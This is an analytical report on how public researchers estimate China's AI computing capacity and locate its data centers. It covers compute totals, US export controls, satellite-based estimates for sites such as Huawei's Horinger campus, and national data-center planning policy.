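# Where China's frontier AI compute is, and how well outsiders can know

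## What it means to locate AI compute

AI compute is the calculating capacity of chips specialised for artificial intelligence, rather than of the ordinary servers that run websites and company databases. Chinese firms need it to build and run their AI models, and since 2022 the United States has tried to limit how much of it they can get. Open-source analysts study China's AI compute using evidence the public can lawfully obtain, such as satellite images, company filings, tenders, trade data and court papers. They have a rough idea of how much China has but know far less about where it is.

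ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China's supply of AI compute is equivalent to 2.8 million H100s, AI chips that Nvidia introduced in 2022. It gives a 90% chance that the true figure is between 1.8 million and 4.8 million. A companion piece, *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis*, started instead from the work that Chinese models have to do. It also arrived at about 2.8 million, though it describes this method as less precise. Public researchers can link only part of that total to specific addresses.

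The gap exists because the evidence for totals comes largely from sellers. Nvidia and its American competitor AMD are listed companies, so analysts can estimate their sales to China from their filings, which is why ChinaTalk has most confidence in that part of its count. Where a chip ends up depends on the buyer, or on whoever later buys or leases it from the buyer, and the seller's accounts do not cover that. The total of 2.8 million H100-equivalents also includes about 1.03 million of rented compute, which consists of chips outside China that Chinese firms use over a network or under a lease. Chips made in China contribute about 0.90 million, lawful imports 0.46 million, and smuggled chips the rest.

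Location matters to a rival state because inspectors, analysts and saboteurs all need a specific site, which they can't identify from a national total. Any agreement to limit the training of the most capable models would depend on knowing where the compute is, as would some strategists' proposals to disable a rival's AI effort.

### The Chinese developers

ByteDance (the owner of TikTok), Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu are large internet companies that train AI models alongside their other businesses. DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Zhipu and MiniMax are smaller companies known mainly for their models. Huawei makes China's most important AI chips, the Ascend series, and also trains models. In January 2024, the speech-technology company iFlytek released what was reportedly the first large language model trained entirely on Chinese hardware.

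Several of these firms also sell cloud computing, so a competitor of Alibaba may be using the chips in a building Alibaba owns. The owner's name is therefore weak evidence of whose model is running inside.

### Four questions about a building

A piece of evidence about a data center may bear on any of four questions:

1. Where does the building stand?
2. Which chips are in it?
3. Who uses them?
4. Do they train frontier models, or do something else?

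Suppose a satellite image shows six new halls and an electrical substation at the edge of an inland Chinese city, and a county planning notice gives the plot, the developer's name and a capacity of 200 megawatts for the computers. An analyst can now locate the site with some confidence.

But the county published its notice before anyone had bought a chip. The halls might hold Nvidia chips, Huawei chips, ordinary servers or empty racks, and would look much the same from above. The developer has leased the halls to a telecom operator, which rents machines by the month to a cloud broker. The broker's customers are an AI company, two banks and a university. None of these contracts is public. The AI company uses its share to answer questions from its chatbot's users, while its largest training run takes place in another province.

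Conversely, a developer's technical report may give the number and type of chips used in a training run but omit the site, so readers can answer the second, third and fourth questions but not the first.

Even a government with legal powers over the seller has trouble finding out who uses the chips. In *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, Tang and Tran (2026) examine American licences that require exporters to identify the final users of chips in China. They judge such checks very difficult in practice, because a buyer can redirect chips after import and shell companies can hide who benefits. They also note that renting separates ownership from use, so even a complete register of owners would not show who uses the chips.

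### Chips, clusters and power

AI chips perform very large numbers of simple multiplications at once. Most are graphics processors (GPUs) like those Nvidia sells, though Google and some other companies design their own. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, defines an AI data center as one or more nearby buildings that run such chips and share a hardware owner or facility operator. Its rule of thumb for "nearby" is less than 10 kilometres apart.

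In training, chips pass huge amounts of data through a model and adjust its internal numbers until it performs well. Frontier training aims to produce a model that matches or beats the most capable ones of the day. Inference is running the finished model for users. Chips working on the same training run have to keep exchanging results, and a slow connection leaves them idle. A training cluster is therefore a group of AI chips linked by a fast network. Inference is easier to divide among chips because each user's request is largely independent of the others.

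The same chips can usually do both training and inference, and an operator can switch them between the two without any change visible from outside. The type of chip gives a hint about which job it is doing. In *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Blablová and Rahman (2025) looked at 130 Chinese language models from 2017 to 2024 and found that developers had trained over 90% of them on Western hardware. ByteDance and Tencent had said that they planned to use Huawei chips for inference and keep their Nvidia chips for training. On that evidence, a hall full of Nvidia chips in mid-2025 was more likely to be used for training than one full of Chinese chips. But this pattern depended on preference and supply, which can change. Blablová and Rahman left open the possibility that Chinese firms could train on domestic chips, at a higher cost, when Western ones were hard to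 get.

Analysts often know a site's power supply before they know anything about its chips. IT power is the electrical capacity available to the computers alone. Epoch AI estimates that cooling and other overheads add 20–50% to it. Average consumption is typically 60–80% of capacity. An analyst who confuses these figures can be wrong by half before making any assumptions about hardware.

Estimating compute from power adds its own error, because sites differ in how much power they use per unit of compute. The two largest sites in Epoch AI's data are both American. Amazon's campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, has 1,037 megawatts of IT power and 818,000 H100-equivalents, or about 1.27 kilowatts for each H100-equivalent. Colossus 2 in Memphis has 946 megawatts and 1,112,000 H100-equivalents, or about 0.85 kilowatts for each. At those rates, the invented 200-megawatt site would hold between 158,000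 and 235,000 H100-equivalents. That range assumes full racks and chips as efficient as the American ones, and the planning notice supports neither assumption.

### The H100-equivalent and its limits

Since chips differ so much in power, a bare count of them means little. The H100-equivalent (H100e) converts them to a common unit:

H100e = number of chips × (peak 8-bit operations per second of the chip ÷ peak 8-bit operations per second of an H100)

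"8-bit" refers to the precision of the numbers in the calculation. Nvidia's newer B200 counts as about 2.5 H100e. By ChinaTalk's figures, a Huawei Ascend 910C counts as about 0.77 H100e, and an H20, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, as about 0.15. China's estimated 1.5 million H20s therefore count as 224,000 H100e.

The formula leaves out memory and networking, which matters most for the H20. Nvidia reduced the chip's arithmetic speed but gave it very fast memory, which suits inference. ChinaTalk's author thinks it is arguably better than an H100 for serving users, yet it looks like a minor chip when measured in H100e. The Ascend 910C's memory is nearly as fast as the H100's in Blablová and Rahman's table (3,200 against 3,300 gigabytes per second), but its links to other chips are slower (540 against 900 gigabytes per second), a handicap in a large training cluster. Peak speed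 is also a manufacturer's specification, and in DeepSeek's own tests the 910C reached about 60% of an H100's performance.

Counting compute in H100e makes it harder to match buildings to totals, because a large building may account for very little of the total. For example, 100,000 H20s need racks, floor space and cooling for 100,000 chips, but add only 15,000 H100e.

Nearly every figure of this kind comes with a 90% interval, a range that the estimator thinks has a 90% chance of containing the true value. The interval is a judgement that depends on the estimator's assumptions. For rented compute, ChinaTalk's author assigned ranges to known overseas projects and added a multiplier for access that nobody has discovered. A simulation then drew values repeatedly from those ranges, and 90% of the results fell between about 600,000 and 1.8 million H100e. If the multiplier is wrong, the interval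 is too. The author seems aware of this, since he vouches for the national total only to within a factor of ten, a much weaker claim than the published interval.

The width of an estimate's range shows how firm the evidence is. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates Google's own custom chips at 3.1 million to 4.5 million H100e, so the top of the range is about one and a half times the bottom. For China, the top is more than two and a half times the bottom. The same source puts Google's total at about 5 million H100e, which would place one American company above the upper end of the range for all of China.

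### US export controls since 2022

US export controls have shaped which chips Chinese data centers contain. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued the first broad export limits on October 7, 2022. They applied to chips above set levels of arithmetic performance and network bandwidth, including Nvidia's A100. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had lower bandwidth but about the same arithmetic performance.

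A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed that route with much stricter limits on how much arithmetic a chip could do. Exporters now also needed a licence to sell controlled chips to companies headquartered in restricted countries, wherever the chips were going, according to *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips*, a summary by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. Nvidia's next design for China was the H20.

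In April 2025 the Commerce Department required a licence for the H20 as well, which froze Chinese orders. Nvidia announced in July that it would receive licences to resume sales.

ChinaTalk's estimates of lawful Nvidia purchases show what each period left behind:

| Period | Nvidia chips on lawful sale | Estimated chips bought | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 to October 2022 | A100 | 198,000 | 62,000 |
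| October 2022 to October 2023 | A800 and H800 | 237,000 | 155,000 |
| October 2023 to April 2025 | H20 | 1,495,000 | 224,000 |

The next change favoured China. On December 8, 2025, President Trump announced that the United States would allow sales to China of the H200, a far stronger chip than the H20. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) put this into effect on January 13, with case-by-case review of applications. According to Tang and Tran, shipments to China may not exceed 50% of equivalent shipments to American users, and the chips must pass through a US testing laboratory so that the US government can collect a 25% tariff. They cite an estimate that China could buy just under a million H200s on these terms. That would have added about a third to ChinaTalk's total, which excludes pending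 H200 orders.

Sales began slowly. AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) quotes Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, telling Congress on July 14 that exports so far had been "minimal". On November 17, Nvidia's interim chief executive disclosed that the company had sold US$2.4 billion worth of licensed chips in a quarter and then stopped, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Betz (2026) reported in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* that the American approval still stood, but that Nvidia left Chinese data center revenue out of its forecast.

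By then the US government was also moving to restrict rented compute. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on November 19. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if the supplier knows the data center will provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. Data centers that already do so have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence or face future export restrictions. Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now also need a licence, unless the chips are for American-headquartered companies and the exporter reports the transaction. The rule also formally scraps the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from January 2025 that the government never enforced.

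The threshold for "significant" is low. The law firm Morrison Foerster's guide *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives it as 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them reach the threshold. Systems that recommend products or posts on shopping and social media sites are exempt. To apply the rule, officials have to find out who is using the chips and for what, which they can't learn from a data center's address.

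In early December 2026, a Chinese company may buy H200s if the seller has a licence, though Nvidia halted deliveries in mid-November. This permission does not cover Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips, and the new rule restricts large-scale rental of advanced chips abroad. Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen on the day the rule took effect. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reported that they left the dispute over AI chips unresolved.

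## Satellite images of data centers in China

Satellite images can show where a large data center is and how far its construction has progressed. They are weaker evidence of which chips it holds, and they rarely show who uses those chips. Epoch AI's database is the fullest public attempt to measure Chinese sites this way. It began in November 2025 with 13 large American data centers, according to *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. A year later it covered 99 sites with a combined 15.7 gigawatts of IT power, including Huawei campuses at Horinger and Wuhu, an Alibaba site at Zhangbei, and a campus at Ulanqab that belongs to the data center company VNET.

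The figure in H100-equivalents for each of these sites comes partly from satellite images and partly from product specifications, chip sales, typical building times and press reports.

### How Epoch AI measures a site

The search for data centers usually starts with text. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists company announcements, news reports, outside databases, social media posts and an older list of GPU clusters as sources. Epoch AI graded each cluster on that older list by how likely it was to exist roughly as reported. Analysts also find sites by accident. While looking for part of a Meta data center in a business park in New Albany, Ohio, they found others belonging to Amazon and Microsoft.

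Sometimes the text gives only a city or county, and the analysts have to search images of the area. Google Earth and pictures from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites are free. The Sentinel-2 pictures are frequent, and their ten-metre pixels are enough to show freshly cleared land and new buildings. To count the fans on a cooling unit, analysts need pixels of 30 centimetres or less, so Epoch AI buys pictures from companies such as Vantor and Airbus. Knowing what a company usually builds also helps. After reading that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, the analysts recognised the buildings because they resembled an Amazon site in Indiana.

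From above, a data center looks much like a warehouse or a factory. Epoch AI tells them apart by three features in combination:

- Cooling equipment, which appears as rectangular units with fans on top, on the roof or around the building.
- Backup generators, usually diesel, which stand in a row along the side of the building.
- A substation, which connects the site to the grid. In the United States this is usually an open grey yard full of electrical gear. In China it is often inside a plain rectangular building, and the analyst has to look for the cables coming out.

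Up to this point the analyst is describing what is in the picture. Getting from cooling units to power takes a calculation. Nearly all the electricity that goes into a computer comes out as heat, so the capacity of the cooling equipment indicates how much power the computers can draw. Epoch AI took the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and worked out how capacity varies with the type of unit, the number and diameter of its fans and the floor space it takes up. The formula is then:

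IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of cooling units ÷ cooling overhead

The cooling overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting. At a Google building in Omaha, for example, the analysts counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model gave a total cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly what a permit document implied. Epoch AI assumes that a Google site's total power is at most 1.2 times its IT power, so the computers in that building could draw between 175 and 210 megawatts.

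The next formula turns power into chips:

Number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × server overhead × IT overhead)

Server overhead covers the ordinary processors, memory and networking inside an AI server, and IT overhead covers computing equipment outside those servers. To use the formula, the analyst has to know which chip is in the building. A few companies disclose this, but for most sites Epoch AI assumes that the owner installed the chips it was buying about a quarter earlier. The chip type, which largely determines the final figure in H100-equivalents, therefore comes from sales data.

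Based on the specifications, the true cooling capacity could be as much as double the model's estimate or as little as half, depending on how the operator runs the equipment. Epoch AI has not seen errors that large in practice. Its estimates were nearly perfect in the two cases where it obtained the true cooling capacity. When it could only compare the model's results with other figures, such as a known number of chips, the results were between 77% and 118% of those figures. Epoch AI concludes that an estimate of IT power will be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value four times in five.

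That record probably overstates the model's accuracy somewhat, because Epoch AI tuned the model on the same reference cases. The worked examples it describes are also all American, and Chinese buildings may use different equipment. Misidentifying the type of equipment causes a larger error than miscounting a fan. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, analysts mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers, and the model gave 1.5 gigawatts. They noticed the mistake because that figure was unrealistic for a building of that size, but a mistake that only doubled the figure would be harder to catch.

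### Huawei's campus at Horinger

The best-documented Chinese case is Huawei's campus at Horinger, near Hohhot in Inner Mongolia. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch AI measured it. The campus has three zones, West, South and North, on land where developers demolished villages. All three contain nearly identical three-storey buildings.

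In an image from August 18, 2026, one building in the North zone has three cooling towers and a few small chillers on its roof, and its neighbour has no visible cooling equipment. The buildings in the South zone have many more towers and chillers. Modern AI servers tend to use more than ten times as much power in the same space as the industry average, so they need much more cooling. Cottier and Bye therefore left the North zone out of their estimate. It is fairly safe to infer that the North zone doesn't house these servers, since its cooling units had not changed for at least six months and Huawei is unlikely to have been halfway through installing them.

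That left four buildings that looked complete, two in the West zone and two in the South. Cottier and Bye estimate from the buildings' cooling equipment that their combined IT power is 286 megawatts. If the model is as accurate here as Epoch AI believes it is in general, there is an 80% chance that the true figure is between about 204 and 400 megawatts.

The images also contain signs that some of the buildings were running. One shows what looks like condensed water vapour above a cooling tower. In others, the fans have coloured "ghosts". Satellite cameras often record each colour at a slightly different moment, so a moving fan blade leaves coloured traces while a stationary one does not. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* dates the evidence building by building:

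| Building | What images showed | Epoch AI's opening date |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (West) | Moving fans in June 2025, apparent vapour in March 2026 | June 2025 |
| 4 (South) | Moving fans and parked cars in May 2026 | May 2026 |
| 5 (South) | Moving fans in August 2026 | August 2026 |
| 2 (West) | A finished exterior, no sign of operation | December 2026 (estimate) |

Moving fans show that something inside was giving off heat, but not how many racks were full or what the computers were doing. For Building 2, the only evidence was a local government announcement that the developer had completed an acceptance filing around September 23, 2026. Epoch AI assumed that installing the servers would take another three months.

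The next adjustment uses an occupancy rate that doesn't come from images. About 76% of the racks in the Horinger New Area, the development zone around the campus, are reportedly in use, so Epoch AI multiplies each building's capacity by that figure. This brings the three running buildings to 170 megawatts, and all four to 216. But Huawei's own halls could be fuller or emptier than the zone as a whole.

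The types and numbers of chips are also inferred. Huawei's documents indicate that the campus has "hypernode" servers, which Huawei designed mainly for training and running large models, so much of the site is probably for AI. To estimate which chips the servers contain, Cottier and Bye used Huawei's sales over time and assumed that chips went into use four months after sale. By this estimate, the first building has mostly Ascend 910C chips and some older 910Bs, and the later buildings have only 910Cs. The total is about 105,000 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs, or 81,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000.

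The top of that interval is almost four times the bottom. Uncertainty about the cooling equipment alone would make the top a little over twice the bottom, so much of the width must come from the assumptions about racks and chips. Cottier and Bye check the result against Huawei's sales. Huawei had sold an estimated 907,000 Ascend 910Cs by the end of March 2026, and Horinger would account for about 11% of them. This makes the estimate plausible, but the test is weak because an estimate several times higher would also have fitted within the total.

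Epoch AI's estimate for Horinger fell from 117,000 H100e on September 4, 2026, to 81,000 on November 6. The September figure comes from a copy of Epoch AI's data on the website Globaia, which also lists four running buildings and 242 megawatts for the site. *AI data centers updates*, Epoch AI's log of changes to the database, records the last cut, from 89,000 to 81,000. Most of the drop in power since September is because Epoch AI no longer counted Building 2 as open.

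The September version had assumed that each building opened three months after its structure was finished, which put Building 4's opening in July 2025. But an image from March 2026 still showed a crane over Building 4, and Epoch AI moved its opening date to May 2026. It also moved Building 2's opening date from February to December 2026. In both cases the rule was more than ten months too early. The error also affects the chip estimate, because Epoch AI infers the type of chip from a building's opening date.

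Cottier and Bye put Horinger at 7% of the size of Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data center. Epoch AI has since raised its figure for Colossus 2 to 1,475,000 H100e, about 18 times Horinger's. Colossus 2 has 1,246 megawatts of power, about seven times as much as Horinger, but Huawei's chips need about two and a half times as much power for the same peak performance.

Epoch AI projects that Horinger will reach 141,000 H100e in early 2028, when a fifth building opens. According to one report, the campus could eventually have as many as 50 buildings, but outsiders cannot confirm such a plan from satellite images until land clearing begins.

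### Ulanqab, Wuhu and Zhangbei

Epoch AI has searched for AI data centers across China's major hubs and examined several of the leading candidates in depth. Cottier and Bye think only two of those examined, Ulanqab and Wuhu, are likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

The estimate for Ulanqab, also in Inner Mongolia, is higher than Horinger's, but the evidence is thinner. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* puts the site at 221 megawatts and 123,000 H100e, in four running buildings. Images show when VNET began clearing the land (late March 2024), when the chillers arrived and when the roofs went on. Epoch AI again dates each opening to three months after the building looked complete, a rule that failed for two buildings at Horinger. This matters less now because Epoch AI judged from a March 2026 image that all four buildings were in operation, though it does not say what sign of activity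 it saw.

Epoch AI does not mention reducing its Ulanqab estimate to account for empty racks. If a quarter of the racks were empty, as in the Horinger zone, the estimate would fall to about 93,000 H100e. The chips are supposedly Ascend 910Cs, based on what was available at the time.

Epoch AI names ByteDance as the possible owner and user of the chips, but labels both "speculative", the weakest of its three grades after "confident" and "likely". VNET has said that the campus is oriented towards large language models and handles requests related to training. That is more than is known about the work done at most Chinese sites, but VNET has a commercial interest in attracting tenants, and it does not identify a model or a customer. Listing Ulanqab as "ByteDance's training cluster" would therefore combine a guess about the tenant with a guess about the chips.

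Construction has slowed too. The five eastern buildings each took roughly a year from land clearing to operation, but four western buildings were still unfinished in mid-2026, after VNET cleared the land for them in late 2024. Epoch AI still expects nine buildings to be running by late 2027 or early 2028, with 700 megawatts and 388,000 H100e. That would make Ulanqab nearly five times as large as Horinger is today.

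Epoch AI put Huawei's other campus, at Wuhu in eastern China, at about 97,000 H100e until November 6, when it lowered its estimates for both Wuhu and Horinger. The new Wuhu figure is presumably between 81,000 and 97,000, since Cottier and Bye wrote six days later that Wuhu probably matched or slightly exceeded Horinger. Mainenti (2026), in *O grande centro de IA da Huawei visto por satélite*, gives a projection of about 151,000 H100e by December 2027. Public subsidies reportedly cover up to 30% of the cost of AI chips at the site, according to TechRadar's *China's Project Stargate rival is pushing new data centers across the country*.

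Estimates of a data center's computing power depend heavily on the type of chip, which can't be determined from satellite images. Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei* estimates that Alibaba's site at Zhangbei, in Hebei province, has 169 megawatts of IT power, about the same as Horinger. But it estimates the site's computing power at only 32,000 H100e, because Epoch AI thinks the site runs on Nvidia H20s. With the mix of chips that Epoch AI assumes at Horinger, the estimate would be about 80,000 H100e.

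| Site | IT power | Main chip (inferred) | Estimated H100e | IT power per H100e | User, according to Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horinger | 170 MW | Ascend 910C | 81,000 | 2.1 kW | None named |
| Ulanqab | 221 MW | Ascend 910C | 123,000 | 1.8 kW | ByteDance (speculative) |
| Zhangbei | 169 MW | H20 | 32,000 | 5.3 kW | Alibaba (likely) |

The H20 is a reasonable guess for the chip at Zhangbei, because Alibaba was fitting out the site from 2024, when the H20 was the best Nvidia chip it could lawfully buy. Epoch AI's estimate implies about 213,000 H20s, according to Globaia's copy of the data. That is roughly one in seven of the H20s that ChinaTalk thinks Chinese companies bought, and a large cloud company could well have had that many. But H100-equivalents understate the H20's value for inference, so a site that looks minor in the table may be important for serving users.

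Epoch AI assumes almost the same chips at Horinger and Ulanqab, so the small difference in their power per H100e is odd. At Horinger's rate, Ulanqab would have about 105,000 H100e instead of 123,000. This difference is well within the margin of error, but it means the two sites are closer in size than their published figures suggest.

Satellite images of Zhangbei from December 2025 show snow in the fan openings of some chillers on two buildings. A running chiller blows out warm air, which would have melted the snow, so those chillers were probably off. Epoch AI counted only three of the six buildings as running that month. It added the other three from January 3, 2026, because it expected new chillers to be installed by then. The latest high-resolution image is from December 22, so half of the site's 169 megawatts depends on that expectation.

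### A second study of the method

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* examines what satellite images can and cannot show. The trained imagery analyst who did the work had contributed to Epoch AI's database, so the study is not a fully independent check. Its two cases are in the United Arab Emirates and Tennessee, and it uses Zhangbei only to illustrate what a data hall looks like.

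Khazna was building a 100-megawatt data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, and announced on April 21, 2025 that the steel structures were complete. A satellite image from April 3 shows that the builders had not finished laying the foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion in August. Khazna originally promised to open the site by the third quarter of 2025, and later gave December 2026 as the date for the first phase. The images were better evidence of progress than the press releases, and there is no reason to expect Chinese developers' announcements to be more accurate.

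At xAI's first Colossus site in Memphis, the analyst could compare images with published figures. The local utility had said that one substation would supply 150 megawatts, so another of roughly the same size probably supplied about as much. The utility's later statements supported this. The estimate from cooling equipment was much less precise, at 200 to 500 megawatts, compared with a published figure of 300. Aerial photographs from April 2025 also showed 35 gas turbines, although xAI had sought permits for only 15. An aeroplane had flown over the site to take these photographs, which a foreign research group could hardly arrange over Inner Mongolia.

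The study concludes that satellite images work well for following construction at a known site but poorly for finding unknown sites. Once a building is finished, little changes on the outside. In late 2024 the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz had argued that the number of chips, their type and their power use were all hard to determine from satellite images. The study accepts that the images don't show chips but defends broad estimates of capacity. Horinger supports both views, because the power estimate is useful even with a wide margin of error, while the estimate of the number of chips depends on Huawei's sales figures.

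The study recommends that policymakers use satellite monitoring, particularly in countries it lists as having low transparency, including China. It also suggests that thermal images could help. On March 30, 2026, the British company SatVu launched a heat-sensing satellite with a resolution of up to 3.5 metres. That should be sharp enough to pick out warm roofs and chillers, which would be better evidence of activity than snow or coloured fans but would not identify the chips.

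### Which sites the method misses

Epoch AI estimates that its database covers 46% of the AI compute deployed worldwide, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. Some of the Chinese data centers missing from it are large. Zhipu, now known as Z.ai, has finished a one-gigawatt data center full of Chinese chips and switched on part of it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Z.ai powers up 1GW AI data center built entirely on Chinese chips*. The report relied on one anonymous source and did not disclose the location. A site of that size should be visible in satellite images, but analysts need to know where to look. High-resolution images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre, according to the Federation of American Scientists. At the lowest price, photographing all of China once would cost about $140 million.

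Satellite searches are more likely to miss smaller sites. Epoch AI says that data centers under 100 megawatts attract less attention and have a smaller footprint, and that together they could hold a significant amount of compute. With the same compute per megawatt as Horinger, a 100-megawatt site would hold about 48,000 H100e. With the same compute per megawatt as Colossus 2, which has far more efficient Nvidia chips, it would hold about 118,000, more than the whole of Horinger. Satellite searches are therefore best at finding large sites with Chinese chips and worst at finding smaller sites with the advanced American chips that export controls are meant to keep out.

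Epoch AI's database also leaves out data centers that opened before 2024, with some exceptions. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies had bought more than 400,000 A100s, A800s and H800s by October 2023. Many of those chips probably went into older buildings that the database omits.

In cities, a company may lease a few halls in a building it shares with banks, telecom operators and other customers. The tenants also share the cooling equipment, so counting the units on the roof gives the capacity of the whole building rather than the part that runs AI. Small data centers may also occupy ordinary office or industrial buildings, without the rows of generators and chillers that identify a large campus.

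Amazon's standard data center design has no visible fans on the outside, but Epoch AI notes that a building of this type can house tens of thousands of Amazon's Trainium AI chips. Epoch AI expects the design to become less practical as chips use more power. Until then, analysts will sometimes leave out a building that contains AI chips if they treat sparse cooling as a sign of ordinary servers, as Cottier and Bye did in the North zone at Horinger.

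In the United States, documents fill many of these gaps. Operators need air quality permits for their diesel generators, and local governments often put the applications online. These can include the number and capacity of the generators, the address, the owner and even blueprints. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI had six sources for the power of each building, with figures from 139 to 190 megawatts, and settled on 147. Documents can also reveal leased halls in cities. Globaia's copy of Epoch AI's data includes a shared building in Atlanta, partly occupied by xAI. The xAI site draws only about 17 megawatts, and an analyst would have learned very little from the roof. Papers submitted to a county development authority listed 11,000 H100s and about 1,448 A100s there.

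Epoch AI has far less to compare its estimates with for the Chinese sites. It bases the timeline for Horinger on images, the cooling model, company disclosures and chip data, with an occasional local announcement. For Ulanqab and Zhangbei, it does not list company disclosures. There is no generator permit that could be used to catch a misidentified cooling unit, as there might be in Texas, and no application showing how many more buildings the developer plans. The information Chinese authorities publish is scattered across planning notices, project approvals and local government announcements.

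## Planning documents and the national hub policy

Many of those notices and approvals are part of East Data West Computing, a national policy that steers new data centers to inland provinces with spare land and cheap electricity, where they can process data from the crowded coast. Cities and provinces publish targets, approvals and progress reports under the policy, which can help analysts find a site before construction is visible in satellite images. But these documents describe plans, and a project can shrink or stall before any chips are installed.

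### The hubs and their clusters

China's main planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, announced the policy's first four computing hubs in December 2021, in Inner Mongolia, Ningxia, Gansu and Guizhou, according to Data Center Dynamics' *China plans four more data center mega clusters*. In February 2022 it added four more, around Beijing, Shanghai, Guangdong and the inland pair of Chengdu and Chongqing. The official reasoning, published by the State Council, was that most data centers were in the east, where land and energy were running short, while the west had plenty of renewable power.

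Each hub contains one or two clusters, where the government wants developers to build. Sinocities' *Mapping China's inland data centers* describes where the ten clusters are.

| Hub | Cluster | Location | Intended work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing-Tianjin-Hebei | Zhangjiakou | North-west of Beijing | Fast-response work for the capital |
| Yangtze River Delta | Qingpu | Edge of Shanghai | Fast-response work |
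| Yangtze River Delta | Wuhu | Anhui province, west of Shanghai | Computing of all kinds for the delta's industry |
| Guangdong-Hong Kong-Macao | Shaoguan | North of Guangzhou | Processing data from Hong Kong and Macao |
| Chengdu-Chongqing | Tianfu and Chongqing | Inland, in two large cities | Local demand, with some training sent to Xinjiang |
| Inner Mongolia | Horinger | Inland north | Delay-tolerant work |
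| Guizhou | Gui'an | Inland south-west | Delay-tolerant work |
| Gansu | Qingyang | Inland north-west | Delay-tolerant work |
| Ningxia | Zhongwei | Inland north-west | Delay-tolerant work |

The Horinger cluster is larger than its name suggests. It also takes in the data center parks at Ulanqab, according to China Daily.

In *视频丨算力网加速织就 八大枢纽各展所长* (2026), the state broadcaster 央视新闻 summarises the division of labour as urgent jobs in the east and slow jobs in the west. The Star's *China is building an AI future far from its biggest cities* (2026) gives autonomous driving as an example of eastern work, and cloud storage and model training as examples of western work. The policy therefore groups training with storage, which needs no AI chips.

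The latest official total, from the National Data Administration, is 2.45 million petaflops of AI computing capacity at the end of July 2026, according to Xinhua (高 and 向, 2026, *截至7月底我国智算总规模达到245万PFLOPS*). A petaflop is a million billion operations per second. The official figure is for calculations with 16-bit numbers, at which an H100 peaks at about one petaflop. The official total had grown by more than half from 1.59 million petaflops seven months earlier.

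More than 85% of this capacity is in the eight hubs and three newer zones that pair computing with power supply. The hubs also cover the richest parts of the coast, so this share does not show that capacity has moved west. Inner Mongolia had only about one-seventh of the national total in May.

Investment figures are less consistent. In 2022 state television estimated that the projects would attract over 400 billion yuan a year for five years, according to Yicai Global's *China Gives Go-Ahead for Eight Computing Hubs, Mainly in Country’s West*. Sinocities gives 400 billion yuan as the planned total. A newer official figure, more than 7 trillion yuan for 2026, covers six kinds of network, including water mains and logistics, according to 央视财经's *又一万亿级投资周期开启！“算”出我国数字经济新底座* (2026), though it sometimes appears in stories about computing.

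The westward shift is clearer in projects not yet operating. The Star reported in September 2026 that the research company BloombergNEF had found more than half of China's data center pipeline in the north and north-west, though the region's operating fleet was much smaller than those of the established centers. BloombergNEF thinks the region could have a third of national capacity by 2030. Large projects now need national approval before construction, a rule meant to limit speculative building. Central officials should therefore have a fairly complete list of large sites, whether or not they publish it.

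### Ulanqab

Huawei agreed to build a data center in Ulanqab in 2013 and opened it in 2016. For the next decade the city's data centers mainly stored data and backups, according to 虎嗅网's *当乌兰察布遇见DeepSeek* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site. By the end of 2025 Ulanqab had attracted 84 data center projects, most of them for AI, with total investment of over 500 billion yuan, according to Caixin Global's *How a Windswept City in North China Became an AI Powerhouse* (2026).

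*Once known for grasslands and volcanoes, Ulanqab is emerging* (Zhang, 2026) reports higher figures that local authorities gave in October 2026. Developers had signed 109 projects worth more than 700 billion yuan, or roughly $100 billion. They had built 720,000 server racks, of which 460,000 were in operation, and another 22 projects were under construction. Total capacity was 190,000 petaflops, over 90% of it for AI.

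Electricity use is better evidence of activity than signed contracts, because empty halls draw little power. Caixin Global reports that data services in Ulanqab used 4 billion kilowatt-hours in the first half of 2026, 85% more than a year earlier. That is an average draw of about 920 megawatts, including cooling. Data center activity in the city is therefore growing quickly, but all its data centers together were using less power than the single site that DeepSeek now plans to build there.

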